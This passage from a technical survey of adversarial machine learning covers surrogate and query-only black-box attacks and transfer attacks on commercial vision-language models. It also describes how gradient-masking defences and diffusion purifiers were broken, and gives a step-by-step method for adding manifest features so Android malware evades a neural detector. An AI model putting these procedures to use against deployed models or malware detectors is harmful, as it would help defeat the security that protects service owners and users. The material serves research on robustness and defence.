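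1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Choose a type of network that suits the task.
3. Submit the inputs to the target and record its labels.
4. Train the surrogate on these inputs and labels.
5. Use the surrogate's Jacobian to create one new input from each existing one, and add the new inputs to the set.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for several rounds.
7. Make adversarial examples for the surrogate with any white-box method, and submit them to the target.

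The fifth step, Jacobian-based data augmentation, is what keeps the number of queries manageable. Nobody can query every possible image, and surrogates trained on random noise failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like real inputs. The method starts from real inputs and moves them in directions that strongly affect the surrogate's output. It takes the row of the Jacobian for the class that the target assigned, keeps only the signs, and moves every feature by a fixed amount λ:

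new input = old input + λ × sign(row of the surrogate's Jacobian for the target's label)

Suppose the surrogate is the toy classifier from the earlier sections and the target has labelled the input (0.6, 0.3) as A. The row for A is (4, −2), so with a λ of 0.1 the new input is (0.7, 0.2), which lies deeper inside A's region. Subtracting the step instead gives (0.5, 0.4), which the surrogate assigns to B, so querying the target at that point would test the surrogate's boundary. Papernot and colleagues found that switching the sign of λ every few rounds helped. In one test, it raised the share of images on which the two models agreed from 78.01% to 89.28%. They suggested a different reason for the improvement, which is that repeated steps in one direction push pixels beyond their valid range.

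The set doubles in every round, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds. After a few rounds, the attacker can slow this growth by extending only a fixed number of randomly chosen inputs each round, a technique called reservoir sampling. Three ordinary rounds followed by seven that each add 400 inputs take 3,600 queries, compared with 102,400 for ten ordinary rounds.

### Results on commercial services

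Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on MetaMind, an online service that automatically trained neural networks on customers' data. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and got back a classifier with 94.97% accuracy, but no information about its design. They then attacked it, starting from 150 other MNIST images. After six rounds, the surrogate classified only 81.20% of test digits correctly, yet MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made to fool the surrogate.

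In a second run they started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. The surrogate trained from these digits was only 67.00% accurate, but MetaMind misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it. The attacker evidently needs neither the target's training data nor a very good copy of the target.

They repeated the attack on classifiers trained by Amazon and Google, again starting from 100 images. The table shows the share of adversarial examples that each service misclassified. The surrogate was either a neural network or logistic regression, a simple model that applies the softmax to linear scores.

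| Queries | Amazon, neural surrogate | Amazon, logistic surrogate | Google, neural surrogate | Google, logistic surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 (with both refinements) | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

These were blind tests, since the researchers could not inspect the models, but they had chosen an easy case. All three services were classifying MNIST digits, any wrong answer counted as a success, and the perturbations changed pixels by 0.3, which is plainly visible. Amazon's model also turned out to be logistic regression, which is especially easy to fool. The results show that hiding the weights did not protect these models, but reveal little about how hard it would be to imitate a larger one.

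The adversarial examples in these tests came from the fast gradient sign method. Papernot and colleagues also tried the Jacobian-based attack on surrogates for a network of their own, and found that changing fewer pixels made the examples less likely to fool the target. When the attack changed 7.14% of the pixels, or 56 of them, only 14.70% of the examples fooled the target on average. At 28.57%, or 224 pixels, 55.53% did. The original attack had needed only about 32 pixels to fool a network whose weights the attacker knew. It stopped as soon as the label changed. On a surrogate, stopping there leaves the image just across the surrogate's boundary, and the target's boundary may be somewhere else.

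### Transfer between different kinds of model

The surrogate attack depends on transfer, which Szegedy and colleagues had seen between neural networks in 2013. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) measured it across five kinds of classifier: neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. Support vector machines place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples, decision trees apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, and nearest-neighbour classifiers copy the label of the most similar training images.

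They first trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 digits. For logistic regression, more than 94% of the adversarial examples made for one model fooled each of the others. For neural networks the figure was at least 49%. Transfer was weaker within the other three kinds.

Adversarial examples made for one kind of model also fooled other kinds. Of those made for logistic regression, 91.43% fooled a support vector machine and 87.42% fooled a decision tree. Neural networks were the hardest to fool, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27% of the examples made for other models. Taking a vote among all five models helped only partly, since examples made for logistic regression still fooled the vote 44.14% of the time. Some of these comparisons are unfair because the attack on decision trees made much smaller changes than the others, and examples with smaller changes generally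 transfer less well.

In the surrogate experiments, the gradients of the surrogate and the target were correlated, so a step that increased one model's error tended to increase the other's. This fits the explanation of transfer that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014.

### Attacks that use only queries

An attacker can also estimate the target's derivatives from its outputs, without a surrogate. If the target returns probabilities, the attacker changes one feature slightly, submits the input again and divides the change in probability by the change in the feature. At (0.6, 0.3), the toy classifier gives A a probability of 0.5744. Raising x₂ by 0.01 lowers it to 0.5622, which gives an estimated derivative of −1.23, close to the true value of −1.22. Researchers call this zeroth-order optimisation because it uses only the function's values.

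Estimating each gradient this way takes one extra query per feature, or 784 for an MNIST image and 150,528 for a 224-by-224-pixel colour image. Practical methods save queries by changing many features at once in random directions. If the target returns only labels, the attacker can start from an image the target already misclassifies and move it towards the original in small steps, keeping only the steps that preserve the error.

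Query-only attacks avoid the risk that an example will fail to transfer, but the owner of the target can charge for queries, limit them or notice unusual traffic. In a surrogate attack, the attacker does most of the work on their own computer. If a suitable public model exists, the attacker does not need to query the target until the adversarial example is ready.

### Vision-language models, 2025 and 2026

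Attackers can now do this to commercial vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. These models have no fixed list of classes, so researchers test whether they can make a model describe a picture as if it showed something else.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, used three public versions of CLIP as surrogates. CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions. It converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and images with similar content get similar embeddings. The attack starts with a source image and a target image of something different. At each step it crops a random part of each, enlarges both crops to full size, and adjusts the source slightly to make the crops' embeddings more alike. After 300 steps the source still looks much the same to a person, but its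 embedding resembles the target's.

Cropping the source was essential. When Li and colleagues compared whole images, they got the closest match on the surrogates but the worst results on the commercial models, because the perturbation had fitted the surrogates' peculiarities. With random crops, the perturbation has to work on many parts of the picture, so it tends to include details that other models also recognise.

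The table shows how often the commercial model gave a description close to that of the target image. Li and colleagues tested 100 images with three limits on how much each colour value (0 to 255) could change.

| Model | Limit of 4 | Limit of 8 | Limit of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 82% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 11% | 46% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 | 1% | 5% | 29% |

At the limit of 16, about 6% of the range, the attack also succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4.5 and 94% on o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Li and colleagues suggested that reasoning did not help because it took place only in text, after the vision component had misread the image.

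These figures depend on a lenient test. A language model scored the similarity of the two descriptions, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success. Under a stricter test, in which the description had to match every keyword people had assigned to the target image, the success rate against GPT-4o fell from 95% to 13%.

Newer models remain vulnerable. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that the gradients from two overlapping crops were almost unrelated, so each step of the old attack partly undid the one before. Their version averages the gradients from ten crops at each step. With a perturbation limit of 16, it raised the success rate from 40% to 60% on GPT-6 Astra, from 40% to 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and from 85% to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Adding two surrogate models raised the rates to 73%, 75% and 99%.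 At a limit of 4, the attack was still weak on both GPT-6 models.

Claude 3.5 had been the hardest of the three models to attack in the 2025 table, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the easiest of these three, even for the old attack. The two papers used different models as judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the large difference suggests that later models are not automatically more robust. Robustness also varies widely among open models. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), an attack that made Granite-Vision describe a military tank as an ambulance succeeded more than 45% of the time on that model with larger perturbations, but only about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision.

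Success on one model also does not reliably predict success on another. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reported that its method, with a limit of 8, made Claude 3.5 give the chosen description for 26% of images, compared with 7% for the 2025 attack. When Zhao and colleagues ran the same method on the three newer models with a limit of 16, it succeeded only 1% to 3% of the time.

The attacker's goal matters as much here as it did in the 2016 grid. SGHA-Attack fooled Claude 3.5 on 67% of images when any sufficiently wrong description counted as a success. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) also required only that the description no longer fit the image, and reported success rates of 67.71% on Claude 3.5 and 67.46% on GPT-4o.

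### Do real attackers make small changes?

Nearly all of these experiments limit the size of the perturbation. Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that few real attackers face such a limit. They could not find a convincing example of a real system that someone would want to attack and where the attacker's changes had to be undetectable.

The attackers Gilmer and colleagues did find had fewer constraints. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but the viewers will tolerate odd cropping or a border. A spammer can design an image from scratch as long as it delivers the advertisement. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone with a false face can show the camera anything. Gilmer and colleagues also thought it implausible that malware writers would try to change as few of a detector's features as possible, which had been one of the reasons for developing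 the Jacobian-based attack. The attack's other main example, a slightly altered stop sign, was no more plausible, because an attacker who wants a car to miss the sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, and a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

They pointed out that an attacker may not need to alter anything. In their "test set attack", the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many published defences lowered accuracy on clean inputs, which made the defended models more vulnerable to this attack than models with no defence. Crude changes also worked. When they drew lines at random positions and angles across MNIST digits, they needed a median of six queries to fool the defended network described at the start of this section.

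Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of this in a separate passage. He argued that the total number of errors a model can make matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. By that standard, the errors found by the fast gradient sign method are serious even though ordinary inputs almost never trigger them. He also defended research on small perturbations as basic science that might help security later. He thought designers should weigh the accuracy a defence loses on clean inputs against how often they expect to face an attacker. In one example, a defence was worth using only if an attacker was present at least 7.1% of the time.

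Small perturbations are also practical to study. A tiny change should not alter what an image shows, so researchers can keep the original label and score thousands of altered images automatically. According to the 2018 paper, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had intended the task as a toy problem and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder ones. Gilmer and colleagues replied that this had not happened, because the best defences had learned to resist little beyond the particular perturbations in the test.

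Small perturbations still make sense as a minimum test. An attacker who may change an image in any way may also change it slightly, so a model that fails this test will also fail against an attacker with the same knowledge and more freedom. A model that passes may still fail on other kinds of changes, as the MNIST network did on altered backgrounds.

### How NIST defines attackers now

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a standard vocabulary published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack takes place, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For systems that make predictions, such as classifiers, it lists three broad goals: disrupting the service, making the system give wrong answers, and extracting private information. Adversarial examples serve the second goal, which includes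 all four goals in the 2016 grid.

The 2016 grid put what attackers know and what they can do on a single scale. NIST separates the two and lists six capabilities. Attackers may control the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs to the finished model or the source code, and they may be able to query the model. The sixth capability, label limit, covers attackers who can alter training examples but not their labels.

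NIST sorts attackers by knowledge into three categories. White-box attackers know everything about the system, including its training data. Black-box attackers know little or nothing beyond what they can learn from queries, and grey-box attackers fall in between. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. The boundaries between the categories are not entirely consistent. NIST gives an attacker who knows the parameters but not the training data as an example of a grey-box attacker, which would include the 2016 Jacobian-based attack. Elsewhere it says white-box evasion requires only the architecture and parameters, which would make the same attack white-box.

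NIST's six capabilities also do not specify how far an attacker may alter an input. Control over the inputs includes both changing one pixel and repainting the whole background, so anyone who uses NIST's terms to claim that a model is robust still has to state which changes they allowed.

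## Defences that hid the gradient, and how they were broken, 2015 to 2026

The Jacobian-based attack uses derivatives to decide which pixels to change, so derivatives close to zero should give the attacker no useful guidance. In November 2015, the month the attack appeared online, four of its six authors and a fifth colleague proposed a defence that brought a network's derivatives close to zero. They called it defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015).

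### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to compress networks, by training a small network to reproduce the probabilities of a large one. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size and used the method to improve robustness. It relies on a modified softmax, which divides every logit z by a constant T, called the temperature:

probability of class i = e^(zᵢ/T) / (sum of e^(zⱼ/T) over all classes j)

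At a temperature of 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more equal: at 100, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330, instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network on the same images and at the same temperature, using the recorded probabilities as labels.
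4. Set the temperature back to 1 and deploy the second network.

The idea was that probabilities carry more information than labels. The first network might give a badly written 7 a 60% chance of being a 7 and a 40% chance of being a 1. The second network then learns that the two digits look alike, which should make it less likely to fit each training image too closely.

Papernot and colleagues attacked 100 images from each dataset, with nine targets per image and a limit of 112 changed features. The table shows the attack's success rate.

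| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Defensive distillation did not slow the finished network down, and it reduced clean accuracy by at most 1.37 percentage points. Papernot and colleagues also explained mathematically why it should work. For fixed logits, raising the temperature shrinks every derivative of the softmax output, and they expected the trained weights to preserve this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1. Measurements seemed to confirm this. Only 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had an average derivative below 10⁻⁴⁰ on the ordinary network, compared with 7,908 on the network distilled at a temperature of 100. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that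 the defence also resisted the fast gradient sign method.

Papernot and colleagues reported that the defence raised the average share of features an attacker had to change on MNIST from 1.55% to 14.08%. They measured this with the Jacobian-based attack, which stopped at 112 features, or 14.3%, so the higher figure probably reflects failed searches more than the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. They also argued that the defence would not start an arms race, because it was unclear how an attacker who knew about it could adapt.

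### How large logits hid the derivatives

An adapted attack appeared within a year. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that a network trained at a temperature of 100 must learn to produce logits about 100 times larger to fit its labels equally well. The average total size of the logits was 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one. When the temperature drops to 1, the softmax no longer scales down these large logits and becomes extremely confident.

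The toy classifier from the earlier sections shows what this does to the derivatives. At (0.6, 0.3), its logits are 1.8 for A and 1.5 for B, and the derivative of A's probability with respect to x₂ is −1.22. Multiplying all its weights by 100 gives logits of 180 and 150. B's probability falls from 0.43 to about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the derivative shrinks to about −5 × 10⁻¹¹. But the classifier still assigns every point to the same class, so its adversarial examples are unchanged. At (0.6, 0.3), raising x₂ by slightly more than 0.06 still changes the class from A to B.

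Real networks often have larger gaps between their logits. If one logit exceeds another by more than about 104, the smaller probability is too close to zero for a 32-bit number to represent, so the computer stores it as zero. The derivatives are also rounded to zero.

Dividing the logits by the distillation temperature, T, before applying the softmax restores derivatives of a normal size. Carlini and Wagner used these derivatives in the Jacobian-based attack and made two smaller changes. They picked one pixel at a time instead of a pair, and they scored each pixel by the difference between its effects on the target class and on the other classes, instead of the product. The revised attack reached its target on 96.4% of attempts against a network distilled at a temperature of 100, changing about 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed an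 average of 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that this comparison is a little unfair, because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

Distillation had stopped both versions of the original attack. The probability version, which Papernot and colleagues had used in their tests, failed because the derivatives vanished. The logit version still had large derivatives, but distillation made the logits larger, so the attack overweighted very unlikely classes even more. Dividing the logits by the distillation temperature T did not make the fast gradient sign method work again, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

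### The Carlini and Wagner attack

A month later, Carlini and Wagner published a set of stronger attacks. They look for the smallest perturbation δ that turns an image x into the target class t, by solving:

minimise (size of δ) + c × f(x + δ), keeping every pixel between 0 and 1

The function f measures how far the image still is from the target class. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions and chose one based on the margin between logits:

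f(x′) = max(largest logit among the other classes − logit of t, −κ)

With κ set to 0, f is positive while the target's logit is below the highest other logit, and zero otherwise. In the toy classifier with B as the target, f is 0.3 at (0.6, 0.3) and zero at (0.6, 0.37), where B has the highest logit. A larger κ makes the search continue until the target's logit leads by κ.

The margin works better than the usual training loss because its slope is steadier. The slope of the training loss was about 2⁻²⁰ around an image that the network classifies confidently, but about 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, roughly 500,000 times steeper. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later on, and the search moves towards the target without keeping the perturbation small. Logits change almost linearly along the same path. With random targets on MNIST, the average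 L2 perturbation was 3.47 using the margin and 4.35 using the training loss. Three of the formulas that used probabilities failed on about half the images.

The margin also gets around distillation. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies the margin and its slope by 100, and a smaller c compensates.

To keep pixels within their valid range, Carlini and Wagner replaced each one with a new variable w:

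new pixel value = (tanh(w) + 1) / 2

The tanh function lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel stays between 0 and 1 for any w. A w of 0 gives 0.5, and a w of 3 gives 0.9975. The attacker can run any standard optimiser on w without clipping the result.

The constant c sets the balance between keeping the perturbation small and making the attack succeed. On MNIST the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1, while values above 1 always worked but produced larger perturbations than necessary. The algorithm uses a binary search to find the smallest c that works. It also starts from several random points near the image, in case the search from one of them gets stuck.

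This procedure minimises the L2 size. Counting changed pixels is harder, because the count jumps in whole numbers and has no useful derivative. The L0 version therefore works by elimination:

1. Allow every pixel to change, and run the L2 attack.
2. For each pixel, multiply the amount it changed by the derivative of f at the altered image. This estimates how much the pixel contributed.
3. Freeze the pixel that contributed least at its original value.
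4. Run the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution.
5. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, and keep the last success.

The Jacobian-based attack gradually adds pixels to the set it changes, and it cannot undo a poor early choice. The L0 attack begins with every pixel in that set, then removes pixels and readjusts the rest after each removal. A third version limits the L-infinity distance by penalising every change above a threshold, which it lowers by 10% each time it succeeds.

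The next table gives the average number of features changed when there was no limit. "Hardest" means the researchers tried every target and counted the most difficult one.

| Dataset and target | Jacobian-based, logits | Jacobian-based, probabilities | Carlini and Wagner L0 | Carlini and Wagner L0, distilled network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random | 56 | 45 | 16 | 19 |
| MNIST, hardest | 180 | 100 | 33 | 36 |
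| CIFAR-10, random | 58 | 110 | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 150 | 240 | 24 | 29 |

Every attack in the table succeeded on all images, except that the logit version reached the hardest MNIST target only 98% of the time. Distillation made little difference to the L0 results, but it raised the L2 distance from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10 with random targets. When Carlini and Wagner raised the training temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST, the Jacobian-based attack succeeded less and less often, but the distance found by their L2 attack had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

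The Jacobian-based attack was impractical on ImageNet because it searched over pairs of pixels. The L0 attack scores pixels individually, so it could run there. It succeeded on every image and changed an average of 410 pixels, less than 0.5% of the picture, to reach a random target.

Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using the distilled network's derivatives. They made adversarial examples for an ordinary network, setting κ high so that it misclassified them confidently, and tried them on the distilled one. At a κ of 40, practically all of them transferred. Transfer between two ordinary networks needed a κ of only 20, so distillation made this attack harder but did not prevent it. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel accepted that attackers could evade their defence and proposed a new variant.

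### Gradient masking

Gradient masking, the flaw in defensive distillation, turned out to be common. A defence masks gradients if it leaves an attacker without useful gradients but does not remove the adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to resist white-box attacks, but none had a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masking, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two trained networks on adversarial examples, and their claims held up.

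A defence can make the gradient useless in three ways. Some defences include a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding. Others make random choices, so a gradient computed for one choice is wrong for the next. Others use very long computations, which can shrink or inflate the gradient until it is meaningless.

Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to attack defences that contain steps without a usable derivative. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before classification. A pixel of 0.63 becomes 0.6, and still does after a small change, so the derivative is zero. Because the rounded image is almost the same as the original, the attacker can run the real defence to get the output, then compute the gradient as if rounding had left the image unchanged. Each gradient is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over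 many attack steps.

Against random defences they used expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random choices. The table shows four of the results.

| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding: turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations, such as rebuilding the picture from clean patches | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
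| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend: moves the image towards more probable ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Athalye and colleagues broke random resizing by averaging over many more random choices, which its designers had dismissed as "computationally impossible". They only partly broke Defense-GAN, which kept 55% accuracy on MNIST.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masking:

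- One-step attacks beat attacks that take many steps.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient misses.
- Allowing larger perturbations does not help the attacker.
- Even unlimited perturbations fail on some images.

The checklist for gradient masking came with a warning that it might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat a clean result as proof that a defence's robustness did not come from masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that this is a mistake, because defences that add random noise can get their robustness from masking that the checklist misses.

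### Adaptive attacks

The better test is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works and limited only by the threat model. The feature squeezing detector had caught 98% of MNIST adversarial examples from standard attacks, but in the same year *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) described adaptive attacks that beat it with small perturbations. The paper also described attacks that beat a combination of several other detectors, so combining weak defences added little.

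Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that almost no new defences were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all were by 2020. They circumvented all thirteen recent defences they examined from leading conferences, though almost all had come with adaptive tests. The attacks needed no new techniques. The designers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. One defence passed its output through log(exp(y)), which mathematically leaves y unchanged but makes the computed gradients unstable, and removing this step broke the defence.

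Another of the thirteen defences masked the gradient on purpose by keeping only the k largest outputs in each layer and setting the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image altered which outputs survived, so the loss consisted of small flat areas separated by jumps, and the gradient at any point described only the flat area around it. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, which smoothed out the jumps. The best version of the defence also trained on adversarial examples and had a reported accuracy of 50.0% on CIFAR-10. The attack reduced this to 0.16%, far below what such training achieves alone.

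A detector called The Odds are Odd relied on adversarial examples being more sensitive to noise than ordinary images. It compared an image's logits with and without added noise and rejected the image if they shifted too much towards another class. The detector caught standard attacks because some produced images that the classifier labelled with abnormally high confidence, which noise then reduced, while others stopped just across the class boundary, where noise easily pushed the image back. Tramèr and colleagues altered an image until its logits matched those of a clean image from another class, so the classifier was about as confident as it would be on a normal image. After they averaged this matching objective over the noise, the attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detection rate, which the designers had put at 71.4%, fell to zero.

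Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. They also concluded that the published tests had failed to support the claims, but did not conclude that the underlying ideas were worthless.

### Purification with diffusion models

Purification means cleaning an image before classifying it, as PixelDefend tried to do. Later work revived the idea with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds random noise to the incoming image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much destroys the content of the picture.

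DiffPure's designers tested it against attackers who knew the defence and reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). But the defence is both random and very deep, so it can mask gradients in two ways, and computing the exact gradient takes a lot of memory. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that diffusion purifiers noticeably change even clean images, so the BPDA shortcut of treating a purifier as if it returned its input unchanged is little help.

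*ADBM* (2024) lowered the measured robust accuracy of DiffPure to between 41% and 46% with a better test. It computed the full gradient by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them, and averaged it over many random draws. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also gave the attacker the random choices, to find where the remaining robustness came from. It concluded that these defences mostly avoid the attack through randomness and do little to remove the perturbation. This weakness matters less if a real attacker cannot predict the random choices, but an attacker can still average over them.

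Accuracy estimates have continued to fall. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested a weakened defence with only nine diffusion steps and put its worst-case accuracy at 14.1%. The paper reports that this test alone took two days on two high-end graphics processors, which helps explain why many evaluations stop early. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of the field, describes a 2025 finding by Kassis and colleagues that diffusion purification collapses once the attacker computes the gradients correctly and uses enough random samples, even if the defence takes a majority vote over several purified copies.

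Kassis and colleagues also developed an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes, which a denoiser has trouble removing. In *TARO* (2026), this attack reduced accuracy to 0.0% for two standard diffusion purifiers on CIFAR-10. The changes are not restricted to the usual limit per pixel, so the result is not directly comparable with the 41% to 46% above. TARO's own purifier performed much better, but its designers ran this test themselves, on only 64 images.

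Researchers now also use purifiers to protect AI agents that read web pages. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) tested an attacker who knew the defence, computed gradients through all of it and averaged over its noise, but running the attack for longer still lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 points. With perturbations of 128/255, two purifiers still scored 30% and 35% on a sample of ten pages. A change that large can turn any page a uniform grey, so these scores may reflect lucky guesses or an attack that still failed to find adversarial examples.

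### Detecting attacks in batches

Statistical detection checks a group of inputs for signs of an attack. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) compare a batch of recent queries with a set of clean images. They measure how widely the network's internal features are spread and how those features respond to added noise. They then shuffle images between the two sets many times, recomputing the difference each time, to test whether the original difference is larger than chance would produce. This also lets them fix the false-alarm rate in advance. With ten adversarial images in a batch and each pixel changed by at most 4/255, the method almost always detected the attack.

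Zhou and colleagues report that the detector also withstood an adaptive attack they designed, but almost all of the thirteen defences broken in 2020 had passed their designers' adaptive tests too. Part of the method also depends on adversarial examples reacting unusually to noise. The Odds are Odd relied on the same assumption and was broken because of it. The test does not work on a single image, and a batch of harmless but unusual pictures can trigger a false alarm.

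## From digit images to malware, text and road signs, 2016 to 2026

Papernot and colleagues' two main examples of the harm their attack might do were a malicious program that gets past a detector and an altered stop sign that a driverless car misreads. They had tested the attack only on handwritten digits, where a pixel can take any value and the attacker gives the finished image directly to the network. An attacker has less freedom outside that setting, because an altered program still has to run, a sentence has to consist of whole words, and a camera captures a road sign from distances and angles the attacker does not control.

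### Adding features to malware

Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) adapted the Jacobian-based attack to Android apps in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*. They used DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 apps, 5,560 of them malicious. DREBIN describes each app by 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests camera access, calls a particular system function or contains a certain web address. The average app has only 48 of these features, and the average malicious app has 62.

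They knew of no public neural-network detector that worked this way, so they trained their own. The main version had two hidden layers of 200 units. It was about 98% accurate and missed about 7% of the malware. (The accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a detector that passed every app would score 95.7%.)

A pixel can get slightly brighter, but an app either asks to use the camera or does not. The attack therefore uses the derivatives only to choose a feature, which it then switches from 0 to 1:

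1. Compute the derivative of the "benign" output with respect to every feature.
2. Among the features that the app lacks and the attacker may add, pick the one with the largest derivative. Give up if none is positive.
3. Add that feature and classify the app again.
4. Repeat until the network labels the app benign or the attack has added 20 features.

With only two classes, the attack needs no saliency map and no search over pairs.

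Grosse and colleagues never removed a feature, since that might break the program. They added only features from the app's manifest, a file that declares its components and the permissions it requests. An extra line there does not interfere with the code. About 234,000 of the features came from the manifest. The limit of 20 added features kept an app of average size within the normal range.

The researchers attacked 35 networks with different architectures, trained with different proportions of malware. Depending on the network, between 35% and 84% of the malware it had previously detected got through after an average of 10.5 to 17.8 features were added. On most networks the rate was between 60% and 80%. This is lower than the 97% on digits, but the attacker could make far fewer kinds of change.

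When Grosse and colleagues trained the detector on fewer features, using only those from the manifest, the attack's success rate rose from about 62% to as much as 99%, presumably because the attacker could now add any feature the detector used. Defensive distillation helped only slightly.

### From a list of features to a working file

These success rates were measured on altered lists of features. An image is fully specified by its pixel values, but a list of features only describes a program, so the attacker still has to produce a program that fits it. Adding a permission takes one line in the manifest, but removing a web address may be impossible if the malware needs it to receive instructions. Researchers now distinguish feature-space attacks, which change the description, from problem-space attacks, which produce a working file.

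Grosse and colleagues chose changes that should be easy to carry over to a real app, so their results are more realistic than the term "feature-space" suggests. Other detectors read a program's raw bytes and are harder to attack, because changing an arbitrary byte can stop the program from running. One solution is to add bytes after the end of the code, where the computer never executes them. *A Comparison of State-of-the-Art Techniques for Generating Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2021) compares methods of altering executable files.

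A success rate measured on features can therefore overstate what the same attack would achieve with real files. It can also understate the danger, since a malware author has no reason to stop at 20 additions. The 2016 attack needed the detector's weights, but an attacker without them could try a surrogate model.

### Replacing words

The original attack worked only on networks without loops. Recurrent networks, then a standard choice for text, contain loops because they read one word at a time and feed the result of each step into the next. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended the attack to recurrent networks by unfolding them, which means writing out the loop once for every word. The unfolded network has no loops, so the chain rule applies as before.

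Suppose that at each step a unit's new state is half its previous state plus twice the current input. After three inputs, the derivative of the final state is 2 with respect to the third input, 1 with respect to the second and 0.5 with respect to the first. In a real network, the calculation also multiplies by the slopes of the activation functions.

The harder problem is that words cannot change by small amounts. The network represents each word in its 10,000-word dictionary as an embedding of 128 numbers. The derivatives show how to adjust those numbers to make the current class less likely, but a small change to the embedding of "good" almost certainly gives numbers that match no word.

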